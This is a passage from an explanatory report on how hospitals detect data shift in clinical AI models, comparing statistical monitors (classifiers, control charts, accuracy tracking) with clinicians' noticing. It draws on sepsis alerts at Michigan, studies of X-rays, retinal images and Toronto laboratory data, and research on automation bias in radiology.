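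#### Training a model to tell old from new

A developer can also train a second model, called a classifier, to predict whether a record or image is old or new, then test it on examples not used in training. If the classifier does no better than a coin toss, it has found no difference between the old and new data. If it is right 70% of the time, something has changed.

This method can find differences that nobody thought to look for, but it needs enough new examples to train on. It also picks up irrelevant differences, so it might raise an alarm if a hospital changed the font of the text in the corner of its X-rays.

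#### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. One type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small departures from normal until the total is too large to be chance. Dolin and colleagues cite work that used these charts to track the inputs of medical AI.

Suppose a model normally produces 20 alerts a day, and the hospital wants to ignore differences of 2 or less. Each day it calculates:

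S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + alerts today − 20 − 2)

If alerts rise to 25 a day, the sum grows by 3 each day, so a limit of 12 triggers the alarm on the fourth day. A single busy day with 30 alerts raises the sum to only 8, and it then falls back to zero. A chart like this should pick up a large surge, such as the one in sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan's hospital early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a rise to 21 or 22 alerts a day would never trigger the alarm. Lowering the limit would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms, particularly in winter, when flu raises the number of alerts.

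#### Tracking accuracy

The direct method is to compare the model's predictions with patients' actual outcomes. Unlike the other methods, this would reveal the change in the fever example, if the hospital chose the right measure. Suppose every patient with sepsis has a fever. The model's AUROC, which measures only how well it ranks patients, would fall only from 97% before the epidemic to 95% during it, because feverish patients are still the ones at risk. A calibration check would show the problem immediately, because the model predicts 40 cases of sepsis a month and only 10 occur.

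Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predicted sudden kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients about equally well, but their predicted risks moved away from the true rates. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the change.

Labels also arrive late, or never. A model that predicts death within two weeks can't be checked for two weeks, and a missed cancer may take years to appear. Paying doctors to label a sample of cases is faster but expensive, so the samples are usually small, and they can go out of date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes how a sample could go out of date. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts about men are false, and 20% of its alerts about women are. A hospital whose patients are mostly men checks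 alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month, and finds that about 9% are false. If women later make up nine in ten of its patients, the true figure will be nearly 19%, but staff who keep checking 90 men and 10 women will still find about 9%.

Successful treatment makes the figures even harder to interpret. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in a month, 40 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody acted. Doctors respond to the alerts with early antibiotics and prevent 30 of the cases. The records will show that only 10 of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so the share of correct alerts will appear to have fallen from 40% to 10%. The epidemic in the fever example produced the same fall, but there the alerts had become much less useful. A developer who saw only the totals could not tell which had happened, and might try to fix the good model by retraining it to rate these patients as low risk.

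Checking how many flagged patients received antibiotics would help separate the two explanations, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because doctors also give antibiotics to patients who turn out not to need them. Treatments can also change a model's accuracy when no alert is involved. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in England in which a model's predictions of heart disease became miscalibrated over the years, most likely because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol.

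#### Language models

Drafting tools and chatbots need a different approach, because the model itself may change while the inputs stay the same. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, the same radiology exam questions several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that was probably randomness, since these models can answer the same question differently from one minute to the next. A hospital could run a fixed set of test cases several times each month and look for differences larger than the usual variation. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposals because, they say, monitoring remains unsolved even for simpler predictive models.

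### X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

The pandemic was a natural test of these methods. Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system near Toronto. They used a model to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, and judged its accuracy against labels that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports.

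Kore and colleagues compared batches of 500 images from different months. One monitor applied a two-sample test to the model's 14 outputs and 512 numbers summarising each image. It detected the change when COVID-19 arrived, though with a delay. The model's average AUROC hardly changed. They conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect a shift in the data.

The stable AUROC may have been accurate, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and the model may have kept doing its original job about as well as before. The shift still mattered to the hospital, since a model that has never been trained on a disease can classify patients who have it as normal. Alternatively, the labels may have hidden a decline, because the software that produced them had to process reports about a disease it wasn't designed to handle. It is impossible to tell from the study which explanation is right.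 Accuracy for individual findings was more sensitive to change than the average, but it was also very noisy.

The researchers then created artificial shifts by replacing part of a batch with images from one group of patients. In batches of 4,000 images, replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the combined monitor to detect a change. This raised the group's share from 6% to about 11%. For patients aged 65 and over, who were already 62% of the total, they had to replace 30%. Increases in inpatients were easier to detect than increases in outpatients, even though there were three times as many inpatients, so a group's rarity does not by itself explain the differences. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern. They point out that such a monitor might protect some groups of patients better than others.

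Batch size strongly affected whether the monitor detected a shift. When X-rays of men replaced some of the images, a monitor with 4,000 images per batch raised an alarm once 40% of the batch had been replaced, while one with 500 images never did. The hospital system took about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so the more sensitive monitor could check for a shift roughly once a month. A small hospital might need a year to collect enough images for one check.

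### Changes that nobody can see in a retinal photograph

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied changes in the mix of patients. They trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease, using a collection of 130,486 retinal images from several hospitals. The model detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed a specialist, depending on the patient's ethnic group. If such a model were used in a clinic where most patients came from a group with a low detection rate, it would miss many more cases, although no single photograph would look unusual.

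The researchers simulated such moves and compared three monitors. The best was a classifier that learned to tell old images from new ones. After training on 500 images from each period and testing on 500 more, it always detected a change in image quality or in the share of patients who had other diseases. When the new images were of lower quality than any in the original collection, 150 from each period were enough. The false alarm rate stayed close to the one the researchers had chosen.

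A change in the proportion of men and women was much harder to detect. People can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and only the classifier could detect this shift. It needed 30,000 training images from each period to detect it 79% of the time. A clinic that photographed 20 eyes every working day would take about six years to collect that many.

Koch and colleagues mostly tested extreme shifts, in which all the new patients belonged to one group. Detection was less reliable for smaller changes in image quality. Even so, the results suggest that a manufacturer receiving images from hundreds of clinics could find shifts that no single clinic would have enough patients to detect.

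### Laboratory tests in seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing the troponin example at the start of this report. The study covered 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Its model used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, to predict whether a patient would die within two weeks. The monitor needed no labels because it compared the model's outputs over time. To track daily changes, it used patients from the most recent 14 days.

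Two of the hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin in February 2015, and the monitor detected no shift. The monitor checked only outputs, and a model with 91 inputs that predicts death from any cause may give troponin little weight. A heart-attack model would depend on troponin much more, so the same change of assay may not be safe for it. In Bonn, the share of patients with detectable troponin more than tripled, so simply counting those patients would have raised an alarm within days. Together, these results suggest that hospitals should monitor the important inputs as well as the final score.

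The Toronto monitor did detect two changes that sound less dramatic. Doctors at one hospital changed how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) they ordered. One change happened in 2015 and the other in 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. After these shifts, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 12 percentage points lower. A model can learn from whether a doctor ordered a test, as with the kidney function tests in the pneumonia records, so a change in ordering can alter its predictions even if the patients are the same.

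The Toronto study found no overall shift from COVID-19, although its 14-day comparison showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. Two of the study's seven hospitals belonged to Trillium, where Kore and colleagues had detected the pandemic in X-rays. The same event can be obvious in one kind of data and brief or invisible in another, so a single monitor for a whole hospital would not be enough.

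Subasri and colleagues also used the monitor to trigger retraining, and report that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 44 percentage points over that of the unchanged model. That figure looks implausibly large, since the unchanged model would have had to be almost useless and the retrained one almost perfect. Retraining may have helped, but hospitals shouldn't expect a gain that large.

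### Doubt about a single scan

Population-level monitoring doesn't show a radiologist whether to trust a particular result. Stanford HAI describes a method designed to do this for software that detects bleeding in the brain. Five other models with different designs analyze the same scan. The radiologist can be more confident in the main product's result if all five agree with it, and should look again if few do. The method is practical for hospitals that buy commercial software because it doesn't require access to the product's inner workings.

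The researchers tested it on nearly 3,000 scans. When the product reported a bleed, warnings about disagreement consistently improved accuracy, and the benefits clearly outweighed the false alarms. When the product reported no bleed, the warnings' value depended on how common bleeds were. In a hospital where bleeds are rare, nearly all the negative results are correct, so most of the warnings would make a radiologist recheck a normal scan.

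This method measures uncertainty about individual patients, so it could miss a shift that causes all six models to make the same error. If a new scanner made a faint bleed look like normal tissue, all six might classify the scan as having no bleed. In the study, the method's errors usually involved scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with extremely subtle bleeds. It also worked less well for some groups by sex, age and race. Training the five models requires labelled scans for each new use, which smaller hospitals may not have.

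### Alarms about harmless changes

A monitor can correctly detect a change that has no effect on a model's predictions, and so waste the time of the people who investigate it. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two public models for chest X-rays. An image model first converts a picture into a long list of internal numbers, then calculates its predictions from them. The researchers altered these numbers in six ways that left every prediction the same. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

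They also changed the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and different brightness. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. However, the internal monitor's signal was a poor guide to how much the predicted probabilities had worsened, and measures based on the outputs predicted this better. For other kinds of harm, such as worse ranking of patients, an internal measure did best. This was a small laboratory study, and neither model met the researchers' own standard for accuracy on these images, so the percentages may not apply to products in hospitals. The test with altered internal numbers still proves the basic point, because a change that leaves every prediction the same cannot have harmed a patient through the model.

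An output monitor can also miss harmful shifts. In the fever example, the outputs stayed exactly the same while the predictions became badly wrong, so a hospital can't assume a model is safe because no alarm has gone off. An alarm doesn't prove harm either, so the sensible response is to collect labels for a sample of recent patients and check whether accuracy has fallen. This takes far less work than labelling every month's cases, but it won't catch shifts that don't set off an alarm.

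### What monitors find that people miss

None of these experiments asked clinicians whether they had noticed the changes, so any comparison with people is partly guesswork. Kore and colleagues say the changes in X-rays during the pandemic were obvious to radiologists, and their monitor detected them late. The monitor's advantage was in detecting smaller changes. A radiologist who reads a few dozen images a day would be unlikely to notice that the share of patients under 35 had risen from 6% to 11%.

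Monitors have a clearer advantage when the change is invisible or very slow. Nobody could have noticed the shift in the proportion of men and women by looking at retinal photographs, though the clinic's appointment list would have shown it at once. A gradual loss of calibration over nine years would also be hard to notice on a ward, where staff change and each sees a small share of the patients. The D-dimer example is less certain, because the doctors at that hospital may well have known that they were ordering different numbers of tests. But they would have had no reason to connect this with a model that predicts deaths.

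The monitors could not identify what caused the shifts they detected, and Kore and colleagues note that there is no trustworthy automatic way to do so. After an alarm like the one in Toronto, somebody would still have to go to the wards and ask why doctors had changed the tests they ordered.

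## Why can clinicians notice a shift that engineers miss?

Sometimes the staff report the problem themselves. In the spring of 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained about the number of sepsis alerts. The hospital stopped the alerts, and researchers later calculated how much the number had risen.

### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

The hospital was using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, with an alert threshold of 6. The hospital's first COVID-19 patients arrived in March 2020, and nurses began to report far more sepsis alerts than usual. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, as saying the alerts had reached "levels that felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

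Wong, Cao and colleagues, including Singh, measured the surge in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They collected the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined them up by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
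|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 days before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The number of inpatients fell by 35% between the week starting 21 days before the first case and the week starting 21 days after it, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Total alerts still rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

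The cancelled operations explain only part of this. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. So the loss of healthier patients can account for a rise from 9% to 14% at most. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than the hospitals' usual ones, or whose COVID-19 produced the same signs as sepsis.

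Singh and his co-authors have described the episode in two ways. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerts spurious and says the pandemic had changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious because they did not test whether the alerts were correct. Many of the alerts may have concerned patients in danger, since more than a quarter of COVID-19 patients in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died.

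The hospital had a good reason to pause the alerts in either case. Staff can answer only so many alerts, and the usual response to a sepsis alert is meant for bacterial infections, so it may not suit a patient with a virus. But the pause also stopped any correct warnings the model was still giving, and the study did not measure that loss.

### Six alerts in a day on one ward

Staff on a single ward would easily have noticed the surge in alerts. On a ward of 30 patients, an average of 2.7 would have triggered an alert each day before the pandemic, and 6.3 three weeks after the first case. But numbers this small vary a lot by chance, so a nurse who sees six alerts in one day might reasonably be unsure whether anything has changed.

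The Poisson distribution gives a rough answer. If events happen independently at an average of m a day, the chance of exactly k events in a day is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The chance of six or more alerts is about 6% when m = 2.7 and 60% when m = 6.3.

One such day is weak evidence of a shift, because in a hospital with 30 wards of this size, one or two would have six or more alerts on an ordinary day. Three such days in a row on the same ward would be much stronger evidence. The chance of this on any particular three days is about 1 in 5,500 at the old rate and more than 1 in 5 at the new rate.

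These figures assume that alerts are independent between patients and from one day to the next. The second assumption is clearly wrong, because a patient with a high score on Monday will often still have one on Tuesday. A few very ill patients could keep a ward at six alerts a day for most of a week, so the true chance of a three-day run is well above 1 in 5,500. A nurse on the ward can allow for this without calculation, because she knows whether the six alerts concern the same patients as yesterday. Complaints from several wards at once would be hard to explain by a few unusual patients.

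### Hearing about a change early

Clinicians often know about a change before the data reflect it. Suppose an emergency department adds a lactate test to every patient's standard blood tests, starting on Monday. If a sepsis model was trained on data from years when doctors ordered lactate only for patients who worried them, it may now give high scores to people with sprained ankles. Finlayson and colleagues warn that routine orders of this kind can artificially inflate risk scores. The department's staff know about the change on Monday morning, but a monitor that compares the last two weeks of data with older data may need several days to detect the effect.

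The doctors will make the connection only if they know the model uses lactate orders, which is another reason to list the inputs on the label. The engineers have the opposite problem. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), people who run machine-learning systems told interviewers that they could easily detect a shift but struggled to tell a technical fault from a harmless change. They asked analysts who knew about events such as a marketing campaign or a supply disruption. The interviews were not specific to health care, but a hospital's engineers would need to ask its nurses and doctors similar questions.

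### Knowing how the data are made

Staff also know what happens to a patient before anything reaches the computer. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin with a surgical pen beside a suspicious mole. In the 2019 test mentioned earlier, Winkler and colleagues compared a neural network's results for the same moles before and after marking, as Finlayson and colleagues explain. The marks changed the network's specificity for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, by up to 40%. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study of a different network, describes the error as upgrading benign moles that had marks next to them.

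If specificity fell by 40 percentage points, from 85% to 45% for example, the number of false alarms among 100 benign moles would rise from 15 to 55. The likely explanation is label leakage, as with the chest drains on X-rays. Doctors mark the moles that worry them, so a network can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer.

Suppose a clinic hires a nurse who marks every mole before photographing it, so that nobody mixes them up. The network then returns many more positive results. An engineer who saw only the totals might think the clinic was getting more worrying referrals. If the engineer looked at the photographs, they would probably spot the ink but not know whether it was new or what it was for. Any of the nurse's colleagues could explain it. Finlayson and colleagues add that dermatologists, family doctors and patients may mark moles at different rates or in different ways, so the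 same software could perform differently for each group.

Whether ink matters also depends on what the model is for. The later melanoma study kept images with ink marks. It described the marks as probably less of a problem because every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal, so there were no benign moles that the model could mistake for melanoma. It still noted a risk that thicker, more suspicious melanomas were outlined more often than thin ones. Only someone who knows who marks lesions and when can judge how large that risk is.

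### Judging the same patient separately

A clinician at the bedside has evidence the model lacks. In the fever example from the previous section, a viral epidemic left the model's inputs and outputs unchanged. But a doctor would hear the feverish patients cough and learn that their families had the same illness. The doctor would soon disagree with a score that gave each patient a 40% risk of bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that clinicians watch for this kind of mismatch between a model's predictions and their own judgement.

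How quickly a doctor could become suspicious depends on how good the alerts were to begin with. In that example, the share of flagged patients with sepsis fell from 40% to 10%. If a doctor learns the diagnoses of ten flagged patients, the chance that at most one had sepsis is about 5% before the epidemic and 74% during it. Finding at most one case among ten patients is therefore enough to justify a call to the governance committee.

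Doctors find it much harder to notice when an already poor alert gets worse. About 13% of the alerts from the first version of Epic's model were right when researchers tested it at Michigan. A doctor would have to see 22 flagged patients in a row without sepsis before that rate became an unlikely explanation (a chance of under 5%). Even if the rate halved, only about a quarter of groups of 22 flagged patients would contain no sepsis cases. Most doctors would therefore miss the change, and those who had long ago stopped expecting the alerts to be right would have no reason to look for it.

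This works only if the doctor forms an opinion independently of the score, because a doctor who reads the score first may come to agree with it.

### Seeing outcomes before the codes

Ward staff usually learn what was wrong with a patient well before a developer does. Suppose a patient triggers a sepsis alert on Monday. By Wednesday, blood cultures have grown no bacteria, a test for a virus is positive, and the doctor stops the antibiotics. The patient goes home the following week, and a coder then assigns the diagnosis codes that a developer might use to check the alert.

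The clinicians who can notice a shift are mainly those who care for the same patient for several days, which emergency doctors seldom do. A family doctor may learn months later about a cancer that image-reading software missed, but is unlikely to know that a hospital used the software.

### How experts recognise a pattern

Psychologists studied this sort of judgement long before hospitals had machine learning. In the 1980s Gary Klein and his colleagues wanted to know how the commanders of firefighting crews made good decisions with no time to compare their options. The researchers expected commanders to weigh up two possibilities. In fact, commanders usually thought of only one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe the process, which Klein called recognition-primed decision making:

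1. The commander notices cues and matches them to patterns remembered from earlier fires.
2. The match brings a plausible action to mind.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the action, to see whether it would work in this building.
4. If it would, the crew does it. If not, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next most plausible action.

Experts can recognise a pattern without being able to explain it. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in newborn intensive care. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. The researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A developer who based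 an infection alert for babies on the signs in adults would have got those few cues backwards.

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the same interview method to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease of small newborns in which part of the bowel dies. It kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it, and early treatment is critical. The early signs include a swelling belly, milk left in the stomach and traces of blood in the stool. Nearly every baby in intensive care has some of these at some point, so any one sign is weak evidence of the disease. Textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late ones.

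The 19 nurses in the study looked at combinations of signs. One or two early bowel signs made them slightly suspicious, so they looked for more. If a baby had two or more, along with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge so that staff could stop feeding the baby by mouth or tube. They called the doctor immediately for any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen. The nurses also compared each baby with its own record and checked the chart for a harmless explanation before worrying. A monitor that tests one input at a time would miss most of what the nurses considered.

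Militello expected expert nurses to differ from less experienced ones but found few differences, and suggested that two years of nursing might be enough to learn these strategies. That is encouraging for hospitals with many junior staff. But the study used nurses' memories of selected cases to explain how they reasoned, and did not measure how often they were right.

### When to trust a clinician's hunch

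Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had mostly documented its successes. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes reliable only when the situation offers cues that regularly go with particular outcomes and people get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

A nurse who cares for sick babies meets both conditions reasonably well, because the illness produces early signs, she sees many babies, and she learns within a day or two whether a baby was ill. Someone who predicts share prices meets neither condition. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had strong hunches about which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients,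 and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

People can't tell a good hunch from a bad one by how confident they feel, because both feel the same. Clinicians also can't expect to beat a good model in general. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with little difference in the other 65.

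That record doesn't settle who will notice a shift, because a formula needs stable conditions to keep its advantage. Kahneman and Klein list such conditions among the requirements for using a formula, and say that people must keep monitoring both the algorithm and its surroundings. They also say that genuine experts can recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern. COVID-19 was new to every nurse in early 2020, but an experienced nurse could still tell that a patient did not look like the usual case of sepsis.

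However, recognising an unusual patient and recognising a faulty model are different skills. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others that seem closely related. A nurse sees sick patients every day and learns how they fared. She might meet a dataset shift once in several years, and might never find out whether her suspicion was correct. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, governance committees should trust her more when she reports that five flagged patients did not have sepsis than when she concludes that the model has stopped working.

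The Michigan episode is weaker evidence for clinical pattern recognition than it might seem. Both Singh and Wong et al. report that the nurses complained about too many alerts, and noticing that a device goes off twice as often as it used to takes no clinical training. The nurses may also have thought the alerts were wrong, but neither account mentions this.

### A checklist of changes to report

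*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* includes a checklist of 14 kinds of change, each with tasks for the governance committee and for frontline clinicians. The table summarizes the clinicians' tasks.

| What may have changed | Example | What clinicians should do |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring devices | A new troponin assay | Report changes in how staff collect data |
| Codes and record-keeping | The move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 | Report changes that IT may miss, such as new note templates |
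| Record software | An update that redefines an input | Report mismatched inputs, or a model that behaves differently afterwards |
| Patients | A city hospital takes over rural practices | Report patients unlike those the service usually sees |
| Type of clinic | A specialist hospital's model in a community clinic | Report outputs that make less sense there |
| Treatment | Wider use of statins | Report risks that are consistently too high or too low |
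| Frequency of a disease | Different rates of pneumonia | Report the same for particular groups of patients |
| Season | Influenza in winter | Report the same for particular times of year |
| Unexpected events | The swine flu pandemic | Report models that the event may affect |
| Payment rules | Higher payments for sepsis | Report models that depend on diagnosis codes |
| Patients' behaviour | A celebrity's diagnosis | Report trends from the clinic or the literature |
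| Clinical practice | New order sets, skin markings | Report even subtle changes |
| Disease definitions | The reclassification of autism | Ask for a new check of the models concerned |
| Use of the AI itself | Overreliance on mammogram software | Know the intended use and watch for bias in themselves |

Some of these changes are far more obvious in a clinic than in a database. After publicity about the actor Angelina Jolie, more women asked for genetic testing for breast cancer risk. A clinic's patients would gradually have come to look healthier in the data, but the receptionist would soon have known why, because the women would have mentioned Jolie.

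A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the type of clinic. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues cites a system for diagnosing cataracts that was over 98% accurate in a pilot study but under 89% in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. A model of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 91% at a university hospital and 74% at a public hospital that served poorer patients. Rather than wait for its clinicians to notice such a drop, a hospital can run a silent trial first, as the checklist suggests to committees.

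Other tasks are unrealistic for a clinician without help. Clinicians can't report that a model depends on diagnosis codes unless they know its inputs, and they can't see how an update has matched one field to another. Judging calibration, meaning whether predicted risks are consistently too high or too low, requires many patients. By a standard sample-size calculation, it would take about 150 patients with known outcomes to distinguish a true risk of 20% from a predicted risk of 12% with reasonable certainty. A committee can collect those cases in a few months, but a single doctor might need years. The checklist assigns calibration monitoring to committees, so clinicians' impressions are only an extra source of information about it.

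The checklist is based on published examples of failure and the experience of its authors, who did not test whether hospitals that use it discover shifts sooner. Fourteen questions about every model would be too many for a busy ward, so a hospital could instead pick the few changes that matter for each system. For the imaginary heart-attack model, the emergency department might only need to report a new troponin assay, a new set of standard tests for chest pain, or an unusual group of patients.

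### Would a count of alerts have been enough?

A simple monitor would have caught the surge in sepsis alerts. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% across the 24 hospitals. A rule that notified someone when the weekly share passed 12% would have triggered by the end of the third week of the pandemic, and Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week.

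We cannot tell from this whether the rule would have flagged the problem before the nurses did. They must have complained before the pause, but Wong and colleagues do not give the date of the first complaint. An average over 24 hospitals also fluctuates much less than the figures for one. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, but results at smaller ones varied.

Whether a monitor detects a shift also depends on what it counts. A monitor of total alerts would have missed the shift in the second week. The total was still 911 a day, well within its usual range, because the hospitals were emptying while the remaining patients triggered more alerts. Engineers who knew that surgeons had cancelled operations would have had a reason to look at the share of patients who triggered alerts instead of the total.

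### Who finds faults in practice

Few studies have compared clinicians with monitors directly. The closest evidence comes from older alerts that follow fixed rules, such as a reminder to test the thyroid of anyone who has taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. Like machine-learning models, these alerts fail when their inputs change. In one hospital system, the drug's internal code changed and nobody updated the rule, so the reminder stopped appearing for new patients.

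*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the doctors in charge of hospitals' information systems. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had experienced a malfunction. Asked how they had discovered malfunctions, 83% mentioned reports from users and 48% mentioned their own use of the records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CMIOs Report Frequent Clinical Decision Support Tool Malfunctions, Survey Finds*. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), a later study of 68 malfunctions at 14 US sites, again found that most were discovered through users' reports.

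These results probably overstate how well users detect malfunctions. Most of the 68 cases came from interviews in which staff described malfunctions they already knew about, so faults that nobody had noticed were left out. The researchers recognised this and also searched records of how often alerts had appeared at four organisations, where they found several previously unknown malfunctions.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, instead examined five years of counts for 226 alerts at a university hospital in Oregon and investigated 21 suspicious patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight were expected changes, and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

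Three of the four faults made alerts disappear. One alert was meant to stop patients from going home without a flu vaccination they were due. Staff switched it off after each flu season and twice forgot to switch it on again, so it was missing for two whole winters. A nurse has no reason to think about an alert that doesn't appear, and Wright and colleagues found missing alerts particularly difficult to detect. Counting a machine-learning model's alerts is therefore likely to work better than relying on clinicians when a fault stops the alerts from appearing.

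The remaining fault increased reminders about heart patients' medicines from about 200 a month to at least 400, and apparently nobody reported that either. Four hundred a month is about 13 a day across a whole hospital, so any one doctor might have seen one extra reminder every few weeks. Sepsis alerts at Michigan increased about as steeply, but the same ward nurses received the extra alerts every day. Clinicians seem most likely to notice a surge when it is concentrated on a few people.

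Counting alerts also produces false alarms. Kassakian and colleagues applied control charts to the 154 alerts that had enough stable history. The charts picked up 18 of the 19 patterns that an expert had found suspicious by eye, but they also flagged 44 other alerts. Investigating each suspicious pattern required talking to analysts, pharmacists and sometimes the clinicians who used the alert.

In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an Australian interview study from 2024, hospital informatics staff said that errors caused by their computer systems were hard to find unless clinicians reported them. One said, "you don't have anything that can alert you". Automated monitoring of clinical AI is still mostly confined to research. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026, mentions only a small number of recent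 reports of monitoring in operation. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how quickly clinicians and an automated monitor detect the same data shift.

Hospitals could make that comparison from records they already have. They could start with a list of past changes whose dates are known, such as a new assay or a software update. For each change, they could find the first complaint in the help-desk log, then run a monitor on data from the same weeks to see when it would have raised an alarm. The list would have to come from the laboratory and the IT department, because a list drawn from complaints would include only the changes that clinicians had noticed.

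## When do clinicians fail to notice or to object?

A clinician's disagreement with a system can be the first sign that its data have changed. For that to happen, the clinician must form an independent opinion, learn about the error and feel able to speak up. Most experiments have studied the first of these, particularly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

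### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where a higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

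| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When 12 suggestions were wrong, an inexperienced radiologist still graded two or three of those mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one graded five or six. These figures may not apply in a real clinic, where radiologists aren't reading mammograms for an experiment and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long. The study also had no readings without suggestions, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway, though that could hardly explain a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20%.

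*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, had nine readers check 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, this doesn't prove that the AI's mistakes don't sway experts, and the mammography results suggest they do. But a hospital where junior doctors read scans at night shouldn't rely on them to notice that the software has begun to make mistakes.

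Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. His experiment tested none of these.

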